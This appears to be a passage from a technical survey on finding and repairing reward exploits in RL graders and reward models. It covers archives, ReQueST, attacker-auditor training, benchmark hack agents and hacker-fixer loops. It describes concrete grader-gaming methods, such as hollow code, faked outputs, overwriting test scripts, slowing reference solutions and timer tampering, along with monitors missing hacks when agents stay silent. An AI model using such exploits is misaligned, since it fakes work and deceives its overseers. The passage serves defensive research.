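The algorithm also has difficulty with rare events. Because no step's reward can exceed 1, it can ignore states that are hard to reach. A bug like the one in Q\*bert can give far more reward than ordinary play, so the team would have to divide all rewards by the largest one. This would shrink the differences between ordinary policies, and the team would need a smaller ε and many more episodes to detect them.

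Later work reduced the amount of exploration needed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues whose bonus shrinks as 1/n with the visit count n. The algorithm's bound grows much more slowly with H than the bound from Jin and colleagues.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites another bound, which doesn't depend on the number of states. It applies to environments that a linear model with d features can represent, and the exploration required grows as d³H⁶/ε². A tester would first have to find suitable features, and collisions, switches and respawning targets make that hard in a game. The two stages are therefore still worth trying for most games, but a search that finds no exploit doesn't prove that the reward is safe.

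### Sorting runs by reward and success

A tester could also keep many runs instead of using a planner to find the best one. In a quality-diversity archive, one axis could be the specified reward and the other an independent measure of success, such as the share of the course completed. Each cell would keep the shortest run found with that combination of reward and success, since short runs are easy to review.

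In the boat example, a finished race would go in the cell for 12 points and 100% of the course. The lagoon run would go in the cell for 48 points and perhaps 10%, so better races would not replace it. The tester would look first at cells with high reward and low success. Cells with low reward and high success would reveal good behaviour that earns too little reward.

A team with a reliable measure of success may be unable to train on it because calculating it during training would take too much time or too many resources. For example, a person could watch one clip from each cell of a ten-by-ten grid in an afternoon but couldn't judge every episode of a training run.

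*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provides small environments that already have two such measures, a visible reward and a separate performance function. Two standard learning algorithms learned to earn the visible reward well, but scored poorly on the performance function in the environments designed to test for faulty rewards. Both algorithms were trained in the ordinary way, without an archive.

No published study appears to have used an archive with these two axes to look for reward exploits. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) keeps an archive of reward functions, sorted by the complexity of their code and the size of the agent's observations, but uses it to design rewards.

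*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) is the closest study to this idea. A process reward model is a neural network that scores each step of a written solution. The search started with correct solutions to school maths problems and edited the text to make the final answer wrong. An edit counted as an exploit if a separate check confirmed that the answer was wrong and the model's overall score still rose. The archive grouped edits into five kinds and five sizes, and kept the edit that raised the score most for each combination of kind and size.

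One model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was vulnerable to padding. Adding confident but empty verification steps to a wrong solution produced 44 exploits when the researchers averaged the step scores, and the largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they used the lowest step score instead, they found only one. If a solution has k steps and an attacker adds m more, the average changes by

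m/(k + m) × (average of added steps − average of original steps)

Adding four steps that average 0.9 to a four-step solution that averages 0.6 raises its mean step score to 0.75. Adding steps can't raise the minimum step score, but rewriting the worst step can.

Shihab and Afrin used the independent check to decide whether an edit was an exploit, but not as an axis of the archive. The benefit of keeping a diverse set is unproven. They repaired the model by training it on exploits from the search, and they credit the improvement to that training, not to the archive's diversity. They also warn against inferring too much from a well-filled grid. In a simulated grid of 576 cells, the worst flaw left after repairing 96% of the cells was still 62% as severe as the worst original one.

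### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A reward model trained on human judgements has no separate terms that a tester can read or add up over a loop of actions. It may also give high scores to behaviour that nobody has judged. One remedy is to search for such behaviour and ask people to judge it.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did this with a method called ReQueST. It first trains a model of the environment on recorded play, so that it can invent runs without carrying them out. It then creates four kinds of run for a person to judge:

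- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs with the highest predicted reward, which may expose an exploit
- runs with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of danger
- runs that differ most from those people have already judged

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. ReQueST retrains the reward model on the labels and creates new runs, until the person is satisfied with the model's idea of good and bad behaviour. For each kind of run τ, it maximises

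J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures one of the four aims and p is how likely the run is under the model of the environment. A large λ keeps the runs realistic. With λ at zero, the software can show the agent in places it might not be able to reach.

The researchers used a simple navigation task to test whether this prevents exploits. The agent had to reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it started at the lower left, so it rarely came near the trap. In the final test it started at the upper right.

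Two comparison methods collected feedback only on runs the agent had made in the training environment, either by maximising the current predicted reward or by acting at random. Their reward models wrongly classified continuing up and to the right, past the goal, as good. The resulting agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model rarely classified a neutral or unsafe position as good and recognised all the unsafe ones, and its agent never entered the trap.

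The navigation task favoured ReQueST, because the comparison methods had almost no chance of seeing the trap. Reddy and colleagues say they designed it as a sanity check in which unrealistic runs should help. In an image-based car-racing game, fully realistic runs worked best. In both tasks, a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so the study doesn't show how well people judge strange invented runs. The test for exploits used only the navigation task and three random seeds.

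A novelty search with restarts would probably have reached the trap too, and a person could then have labelled it. But ReQueST invents runs for people to label, so no agent has to enter the trap, which matters more for a robot than for a video game. ReQueST still needs a good model of the environment, and in these experiments it learned that model mainly from random actions. Recordings from curious agents might improve the model where random actions cover too little.

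### Training an attacker and a detector together

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector alongside an attacker, because language models generate far more answers than people can check. The attacker, called the Hacker, is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from a fixed reward model. The detector, called the Auditor, is a smaller network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that an answer is genuinely good.

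The Hacker receives

reward = R + 0.5 × log A

where R is the reward model's score. An additional penalty keeps its answers close to ordinary language. An answer with A = 0.89 loses about 0.06, and one with A = 0.21 loses about 0.78. The Hacker therefore has to find answers that score well and also get past the Auditor.

The Auditor's examples of good answers are ones that people preferred, which the researchers also checked with a separate measure for each task. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. A high score alone isn't enough to call an answer an exploit, so the method gives each one a suspicion score

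S = (1 − C) × G

G is how far the reward for the Hacker's answer exceeds the reward for the preferred answer, divided by the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether, in the reward model's activations, the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, G is 0.5. If C is 0.2, the suspicion score is then 0.4.

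After an initial period, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is fooling it. It also trains on stored examples it previously missed, so that it doesn't forget old exploits. This works somewhat like curiosity, because an exploit loses value for the Hacker once the Auditor recognises it, which pushes the Hacker to look for a different one that still scores well. But nothing rewards the Hacker for variety itself, so it could keep using one exploit that the Auditor never learns to detect.

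The choice of reward for the Hacker strongly affected what share of its suspected exploits were real. With the formula above, 71% were real. When the researchers instead multiplied the score by a power of A, the share fell to 44%, which they attribute to the Hacker drifting towards answers that were simply good.

In a second stage, they train an ordinary language model and multiply its reward by A² or, for programming tasks, A³. With A², an answer keeps 79% of its reward at A = 0.89 and 4% at A = 0.21. They tried this on sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), needlessly long answers, and gaming the tests in programming tasks. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

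| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | Training with the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The model improved while remaining about as useful. Helpfulness in the sycophancy experiment was 78.6, against 79.2 with ordinary training, and the share of programming tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. In the retraining column, the Hacker's finds reduced all three problems without the Auditor, which suggests that they are valuable on their own. Even with the Auditor, though, the model gamed the programming tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

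Exploits also transferred between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although it wasn't rewarded for agreeing with users. Detection transferred less evenly, as Beigi and colleagues found by measuring how often the Auditor ranked a genuine answer above an exploit, where guessing would score 50%. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 75% to 77%, but transfer to or from programming gave only 55% to 62%. A team therefore can't assume that an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit will recognise another.

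On the problem they were trained for, the Auditors ranked 79% to 84% of pairs correctly. Beigi and colleagues also report that the Auditors misclassified only 4% to 9% of genuine answers and exploits. Both results can't be true of the same set of answers, because error rates that low would mean ranking at least 85% of pairs correctly. The ranking figures are the safer guide to how much an Auditor would miss.

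The Auditor reads the same reward model that the Hacker attacks and learns from the same human preferences, so it is not a fully independent measure of success. If people consistently preferred flattering answers, the Auditor could learn to treat flattery as quality. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. Their method also requires access to the reward model's activations. The experiments took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors and used language models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

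## Language-model agents that look for flaws in automatic graders

Many programming tasks don't need a learned reward model, because a program can check the result. The agent receives a written assignment, works on it in a container and earns its reward if its work passes a set of tests. Searching for exploits then means searching for incorrect solutions that pass the tests.

### What the tests see

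A container is an isolated copy of a computer system, with its own files and programs, that a tester can discard after use. In benchmarks such as Terminal Bench, the agent types commands in the container to do tasks such as configuring a service or training a model. Zhong and colleagues describe each task as having an instruction, a grader and a reference solution.

Test writers have to decide which signs of good work to check for. One task in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, requires a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Hack agents passed it without a working display by faking the installed software, the running process, or the output of the command that lists the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two open.

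A second weakness arises when the tests run in the container that the agent has just used, because the agent may be able to alter programs or data the tests depend on. KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast code for graphics processors, originally measured speed with a timer that the submitted code could tamper with, so an agent's code could appear infinitely fast without being any faster.

### How a hack agent searches

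A hack agent gets the normal task plus an instruction to cheat. Unlike a curious agent, it usually needs no training, because it can use what its language model has already learned about tests and operating systems. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, the prompt presents the job as an authorised security test. If the agent finds no exploit, it is supposed to stop and report failure instead of completing the task normally.

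Nothing in these instructions rewards variety, so testers have to get it in other ways. The simplest is to repeat the attack. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of attempts when it had only the assignment and the container. If every attempt on every task had the same chance, three attempts would break

1 − (1 − 0.435)³ ≈ 82%

of the tasks. The actual figure was 68.6%, because the successes were concentrated on the easier tasks. Repetition helps, but a tester can't extrapolate from the average success rate.

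Testers can also give the agent a memory. Zhong and colleagues allowed the agent up to three attempts per round, and on later attempts it could read the records of earlier failures. In later KernelBench experiments, where the tasks share a grading structure, agents could also read notes about attacks on other tasks.

The agent can also be given a list of known exploits and the grader's code. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded on the same 102 tasks before any repairs.

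| Attacker | Assignment only | With eight known exploits | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 23.2% | 83.3% |

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose tasks that a weaker model could already hack, so comparing the columns is more useful. The list helped two of the attackers a great deal but did not raise Gemini's success rate, while the grader's code helped all three.

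A list also goes out of date. When the researchers moved grading to a separate container, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the list and 30.1% without it. The change had closed many of the listed routes, and the list may have distracted the agent from better ones.

Reading the grader's code can help an agent find exploits it is unlikely to guess. On one KernelBench task, Zhong and colleagues' agents found that they could slow down the reference solution instead of speeding up their own code, which raised the reported speed-up to about 94,000 times. Agents that could read the grader's code found this exploit twice, while none found it in 49 attempts without the code. An agent in training normally can't read the grader, but it could stumble on the same exploit over a very long run, so a tester has reason to let the hack agent read the code.

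Agents told to cheat don't always do so. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) released records of attacks on terminal tasks with suspected flaws. Of 6,289 attempts, 3,632 were hacks, 1,216 were honest solutions and 1,441 earned no reward. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An honest solution doesn't show whether the grader would accept a wrong one, so those attempts were no use as tests of the grader.

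### Kinds of exploit

Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 hacks into 11 overlapping classes. The table shows the nine largest.

| What the agent did | Hacks |
|---|---|
| Wrote code that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 |
| Made up the expected output | 1,071 |
| Met the wording of the assignment but defeated its purpose | 849 |
| Read the tests or stored answers | 529 |
| Replaced or altered system programs | 428 |
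| Used a trivially simple method that happened to pass | 339 |
| Changed data that the grader also used | 322 |
| Added useless code to satisfy a text search | 312 |
| Manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 |

Hollow code appeared in 62% of the hacks. Putting the grader out of the agent's reach would stop many attempts to replace programs or change shared data, but a hollow program can still pass if the tests check too little of what it does.

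Passing a test doesn't show whether an attempt is a hack or a solution, so the auditors used a language model as a judge. It classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The auditors checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand and found no false positives. Even if these tasks had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

Hacks are harder to detect when the agent doesn't explain itself. In a separate experiment, Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious each attempt looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest solutions, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of the hacks. It caught 44% with the agent's comments removed, leaving only its commands and their results.

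### Two audits and an unexplained gap

The June 2026 audit by Zhong and colleagues classified 16% of terminal tasks (323 of 1,968) as hackable. The October audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, which shares several authors with the June paper, classified 22% (409 of 1,860) as hackable. The audits differ much more on Terminal Bench 2.0, where the June audit counted 13 of 89 tasks as hackable and the October audit counted 47.

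*Terminal Wrench*, the April description of the data, explains why the two totals differ. The five benchmarks overlap, and the total of 1,968 includes 108 shared tasks twice. The June paper's count of 323 hackable tasks excludes duplicates, but its total does not. Dividing 323 by the total without duplicates, 1,860, gives 17.4%, so the different totals account for about one percentage point of the gap.

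The rest comes from 86 additional hackable tasks, which the October paper's appendix does not explain. Both papers report 238 hackable tasks in SETA, so the increase is all in the Terminal Bench family, which went from 85 hackable tasks to 171.

| | April dataset | June audit | October audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable tasks | 331 | 323 | 409 |
| In SETA | 241 | 238 | 238 |
| In the Terminal Bench family, without duplicates | 90 | 85 | 171 |
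| In Terminal Bench 2.0 | 14 of 89 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |

Double counting can't explain the increase, because even with duplicates included, the April dataset has only 107 hackable tasks in the Terminal Bench family. A looser definition doesn't easily explain it either. In April, the researchers collected every task with at least one apparent hack, then tested those tasks more thoroughly. Even before the further testing, they had only 395 candidates, fewer than 409.

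The lower figure, about 17%, is better supported for now, because the April dataset is public and its counts nearly match those from June. The published papers don't settle whether the figure for Terminal Bench 2.0 is 15% or 53%, a difference that matters a great deal to anyone who uses the benchmark. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that 28 of the 89 tasks were revised after community review for the improved release, Terminal Bench 2.1, but this doesn't show how many of the original tasks were hackable.

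Both percentages depend on how much effort went into the search. The researchers ran over 40,000 attempts, or about 22 per task, without showing the agents the grader's code. Better-informed agents would presumably have found more flaws.

### Comparing exploits with the correct fix

Rajan replaced the judge with a comparison that a computer can run. The audit's 49 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. An agent has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, and tests determine whether it worked. The reference solution is the patch the software's developers wrote.

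The attacking model received the bug report, the tests its patch had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with a warning not to use that solution as its exploit. It proposed up to three patches per task. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 127 patches, and 25 of them, spread across 14 tasks, passed the tests.

Rajan then compared each passing patch with the reference. If the changed lines were the same, the patch was the correct fix. Otherwise another model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the patch counted as an exploit if any result differed. On three of the 14 tasks, the attacker had passed only by writing the correct fix, so the share of hackable tasks fell from 28.6%, the figure in an earlier version of the audit, to 22.4%.

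A valid patch can behave differently from the reference, so the last column of the table counts only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report describes. Figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input from the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
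| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

When shown part of the reference, Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 of the 49 tasks in each of three runs. It found partly different flaws each time, so it hacked 35 tasks (71%) across all three.

Surprisingly, when the attacker could not see the reference, 28 of the 91 patches that passed (31%) were the correct fix, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) when it could see what to avoid. The attacker labelled some of the 28 as the true fix. Many bugs need only a small change, so the shortest way to pass the test may also be the right repair, such as adding a check for empty lists to a function that fails on them. Rajan notes that the model may instead have memorised some fixes, because SWE-bench Verified has been public for a long time.

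An audit that counts every passing attempt by a hack agent can therefore overstate the problem. The 32% figure is probably the best guide to what an agent in training could find in a few attempts, since it can't see the reference either. But an agent in training gets many more attempts and is rewarded for every success.

All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rates may not hold for the other ten. The method also differs from that of the terminal audits, whose agents could not read the tests.

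### Wrong fixes in training data

A hackability rate shows what a grader permits but not how often ordinary agents exploit it, so Rajan also examined the records used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The training set contained 5,016 attempts, each included because its patch had passed the tests.

Rajan selected one patch per task that differed from the reference and obtained a clear comparison for 873 of them. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the reference on an input that the bug report describes. Many differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A language model classified 60 patches (6.9% of the 873) as wrong fixes. A second model agreed on 56 of these and added others, which gives a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the cases.

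Some of the wrong fixes looked like cheating. One patch made an exception for the exact value in the test, and another checked for the test's random numbers and returned stored answers. Other wrong fixes were incomplete or broke something else. A hack agent looks for deliberate shortcuts, so it may miss a test that accepts an honest mistake, even though reinforcement learning would reward the mistake as well as the shortcut.

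In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the same review classified 5.4% of 485 patches as wrong. In a third, Open-SWE-Traces, a stricter procedure classified 2.3% of 384 patches as wrong. These percentages are much lower than the hackability rates, as one would expect, since nobody told the agents to cheat. Reinforcement learning could raise the share of wrong patches.

Leaderboard scores are a poor substitute for this kind of check. Across 134 public submissions, models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks of similar difficulty. This is weak evidence of widespread cheating, because the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for tasks the attacker could pass by any means, including with a correct fix. When Rajan combined three attack runs and compared only tasks that the attacker could pass, weak tests still had a modest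 effect.

### When the new tests are wrong

Once a hack agent has found an exploit, another model can write a test to block it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 do this and ran the new tests on the reference solution, which should pass any valid test. It failed 65 (61.9%) of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. The errors in six faulty tests examined more closely included a wrong file path and a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour.

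A language-model judge could not reliably replace running the tests. It classified 92 tests as blocking an exploit. Rajan could check 61 of those verdicts by running the test on both the reference and the exploit, and only 31 were correct. In one set-up, the judge labelled seven tasks as repaired when only one was. Systems that repair graders, such as the hacker–fixer loop, therefore need to check each repair against legitimate solutions.

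### Flaws that hack agents miss

Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack four newer benchmarks. The model usually made two attempts per task, one with only what an ordinary agent sees and one with access to the tests.

| Benchmark | Hackable tasks |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 1 of 67 |

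The first result is discouraging because engineers had already spent 404 hours repairing or removing tasks in that benchmark. The low rate for Terminal-Bench 4.1 does not show that it is safer than version 2.0, since the earlier audits made about ten times as many attempts per task. Both exploits in version 4.1 came from an attacker that had read the grader.

Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results, such as estimated quantities and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave a more capable hack agent an hour for each task and told it to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three types of attack. The agent failed on all 61 tasks that finished.

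A much simpler search found flaws in the same benchmark. Rajan took the reference solution's outputs and damaged them in fixed ways, for example by adding noise, shuffling rows or replacing numbers with invalid values. Rajan then ran 780 damaged outputs through the graders of 40 tasks, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted a table whose other essential entries were invalid. The hack agents had not beaten any of these five graders.

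Damaging outputs in fixed ways requires no language model and covers possibilities that an agent looking for a shortcut may never consider, but it can't find an exploit that takes several steps, such as altering a program before the grader runs. A tester who has a reference solution can use both this method and an agent with little effort.

### Training a model to find exploits

Hack agents might improve with practice. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tested whether models that have learned some exploits can find others. It built about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own faulty grader, and a more secure grader checked whether a solution was really correct. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

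The researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, each model found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. For a few exploits, such as replacing the function under test with a stand-in, the models showed some ability only after fine-tuning. The result supports training a hack agent on past exploits to make it more consistent, but about 65% of the unseen exploits still went undetected. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may do much better.

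In the same experiment, EleutherAI trained Qwen models on the faulty graders with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks during this training were honest attempts that contained bugs but passed weak tests. A developer who watches a short, ordinary training run for exploits could therefore see few real ones and wrongly conclude that the grader is sound.

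### Asking the agent to report its exploits

Before the real training run, a developer can do a trial run of reinforcement learning in which the prompt tells the model to look for unintended exploits, use any it finds, and write a fixed keyword with a short explanation each time. Because training rewards successful exploits, the model should use them more often, and the developer can find them by searching the output for the keyword. The developer checks each report, fixes the confirmed flaws, and continues the trial until no new ones appear, then starts the real run with a normal prompt.

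A developer can also add a small reward for each confirmed exploit and a small penalty for each false report. If repeated reports of the same exploit earned nothing, the agent would be more like a curiosity-driven one.

The evidence for this method is informal and comes from a single environment. EleutherAI's models learned exploits faster when the prompt asked for them, which makes one part of the method plausible. The reporting is the weaker part because it depends on the model planning the exploit. A model has to think of a plan to fake a test result, so it can report that plan. But if human raters reward flattery, the model might become more flattering without planning to, and the keyword would not appear. The method therefore suits coding tasks better than conversation.

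### Novelty bonuses and archives

Game testers have used novelty bonuses to spread agents across a map, and something similar might spread hack agents across different exploits. A literature search found no test of a novelty bonus or a diversity archive for finding exploits in task graders. The closest work is by Shihab and Afrin, who used an archive against models that score mathematical reasoning, but their study did not show that the archive itself improved the search.

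The usual bonuses are difficult to apply to language models. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) explains that visit counts don't suit the enormous number of texts a model can write. Prediction error and random network distillation can handle more possibilities, but they require extra networks, which make a large model harder to train. The paper instead applies an elliptical bonus, as Henaff and colleagues did in MiniHack, to the language model's internal representation of its answer. The method aims to improve reasoning, not to find exploits.

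Other reasoning studies restrict the bonus to correct answers. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this and caps the bonus, because variety is easier to produce than a correct answer and a model might collect the bonus while neglecting the problem. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a correct answer more reward if its reasoning is surprising under a frozen earlier version of the model.

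These methods count an answer as correct when the grader accepts it, so if the grader has a flaw, unusual exploits also earn the bonus. A tester could search for these exploits by giving the bonus only for answers that the grader accepts but a comparison with the reference shows to be wrong. The definition of novelty would matter as much as it does in a game, because an agent rewarded for surprising text can earn the bonus repeatedly by rewording the same exploit.

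An archive could instead keep the shortest confirmed exploit for each combination of task and exploit class from *Terminal Wrench*. The agent would earn nothing for another hollow program unless it was shorter than the one in the archive, while the first exploit that used a stored answer would get a new entry. A useful baseline would be an ordinary hack agent that makes the same number of attempts and can read its earlier failures, because that agent already avoids some repetition without a bonus.

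## Repairing a flaw and searching again

After a repair closes one exploit, the next search often finds another. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a hack agent attacking a task from KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards fast code for graphics processors, while another model repaired the grader. The task was to average a large table of numbers along one dimension. The hack agent first overwrote the saved correct answers with zeros and returned zeros. After a repair, it copied the saved answers, and after the next one, it altered the reference program while its own code was running. It then returned correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during the timing. When the grader began checking the timed results too, the agent computed the answer once and kept returning the stored copy, which worked because every timed run used the same input.

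After a fifth repair, the attacker failed three times in a row and the process stopped. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then found another exploit. It did the work on the computer's main processor, while the grader timed only the graphics processor.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) tested a single repair on each of ten benchmarks. It used BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies a benchmark's code and builds an exploit that works on as many tasks as possible. A second agent then repaired the benchmark. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. The other six had design faults that a patch could not remove, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process.

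On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of hackable tasks below 10%, and to 0% on two of the benchmarks. However, the same coding agent carried out both the attacks and the repairs. The loop also didn't include an honest agent attempting the repaired tasks, so a grader that rejected everything would also have scored 0%.

### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues added that missing step in June 2026. Their loop uses three language-model agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver. Each round has three steps:

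1. **Attack.** The hacker gets up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. **Patch.** The fixer reads a summary of the successful exploit and edits the tests or the container's set-up to block it. It can't change the assignment or the reference solution.
3. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the software discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.

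A task goes through at most ten of these rounds. Before the first round, the solver gets four attempts at the original task, and the software drops the task if all of them fail.

Letting the hacker read the grader's code helps it find more exploits. With the code, a weak model may find exploits that a stronger model might find without it. Zhong and colleagues recommend removing this access for the last two rounds, to check that the grader also resists an attacker that can't see the code.

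The other addition is a shared pool of repairs. All KernelBench tasks use the same timing code, so without a pool, 100 fixers would each have to block the same attack on the timer. Fixers put general repairs in the pool, and when new ones appear, the next round on other tasks goes to importing them instead of attacking. A task can't have two import rounds in a row, because it would then stop yielding exploits of its own. On KernelBench, fixers working on 45 tasks made 171 changes to the pool. The final grader for the first task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

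### Results of the first loop

Gemini 3 Flash hacked and fixed the graders, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired versions without seeing their code. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on the first KernelBench task, which uses the same grading code as the other tasks. The documented exploits came from 15 public descriptions by other teams.

| Grader | Attacks using documented exploits | Attacks without hints |
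|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% |
| Repaired without either addition | 52% | 20% |
| Repaired with the shared pool only | 6% | 0% |
| Repaired with grader access only | 2% | 0% |
| Repaired with both | 0% | 0% |

Either addition was nearly enough by itself. The rate for Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from a different developer, also fell from 61% to 0% without hints, so the repairs did more than block the habits of one model family.

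The repairs were less effective on 77 Terminal Bench tasks. The success rate of attacks using documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%, while that of attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%. All the documented exploits tampered with the container in which the tests later ran, for example by replacing its command shell. The most successful one left a background program that waited for the test script to appear and then overwrote it. It worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after.

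One version of the loop, with the shared pool but no grader access, made matters worse, raising the success rate of documented exploits from 43% to 51%. Both figures exclude solutions that a language-model judge considered honest. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the hacker never found attacks that take over scripts, while the repairs added scripts that such attacks could use.

### Repairs that block honest solutions

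The easiest way to stop cheating is to reject more solutions, including correct ones. Automatic repair goes wrong mainly in this way. The KernelBench experiment shows how the mistake can go unnoticed.

To save time, Zhong and colleagues validated the KernelBench repairs by running the reference solution instead of having a language model solve the tasks. The reference never uses `load_inline`, a standard function for adding custom graphics code, although the assignment shows solutions that do. When a fixer blocked `load_inline` along with some exploits, the reference still passed, so the loop kept the repair. The final grader rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, whereas the original grader had accepted 98% and 90%, respectively.

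In one round, a fixer wrote its own test program with `load_inline`, saw it fail and narrowed the repair. Gemini's honest pass rate rose to 94%, but Opus's reached only 22% because a different repair broke the way Opus usually wrote its code. In the next two rounds, the task again imported the faulty repair from the pool, which spread good and bad repairs alike, and both rates fell back to zero.

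Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer an honest solution that had failed and asked for the smallest change to the grader that would let it pass. This restored the honest pass rates to 98% and 92%, and the attack success rates stayed at 0%. The bottom row of the table above describes this corrected grader.

The same correction had a very different effect on the grader from round 5. Before it, the grader accepted no honest solutions and none of the attacks Gemini made without hints. Afterwards, it accepted 98% of the honest solutions but also 61% of the attacks. Much of its apparent security had come from rejecting everything, so an attack success rate is hard to interpret without the honest pass rate.

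A language-model solver reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Terminal Bench loop used one, and the honest pass rate still fell from 76% to 65%. The solver had to pass only once for each patch, so a patch could block every approach except the one the solver chose. In a task about debugging a logistic regression program, the fixer added a test that compared intermediate calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

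### A separate container and three checks

The October 2026 version, by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, changes the task's design before any repairs begin. The software runs the reference solution in a disposable container, records which files change, and uses this to list the files the grader needs. Grading then happens in a fresh container that receives only those files, so an agent gains nothing by replacing the command shell in its own container.

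The fixer can also edit the list. In a task to repair the astronomy library Astropy, the list first included the whole working folder, which let the agent replace the real tests with its own. The fixer cut the list to the one file the agent was supposed to change.

A patch now has to pass three checks:

- A reviewing model compares the old and new graders, and rejects the patch if it weakens a real check or changes what counts as doing the task.
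- The software replays a collection of honest solutions, and all of them must still pass.
- A solver that has seen neither the grader nor the reference attempts the task from the beginning. If it passes, its solution normally joins the collection.

The last check can catch mistakes that replay misses. In a task to build an image classifier, the fixer shortened the list of files, and all 11 stored solutions still passed. A new solver then wrote a program that depended on a file the fixer had removed from the list, and it failed. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its other changes.

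Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna for up to 15 rounds of repair and had stronger models attack the results. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5's attempts succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Grader | Honest solutions accepted | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
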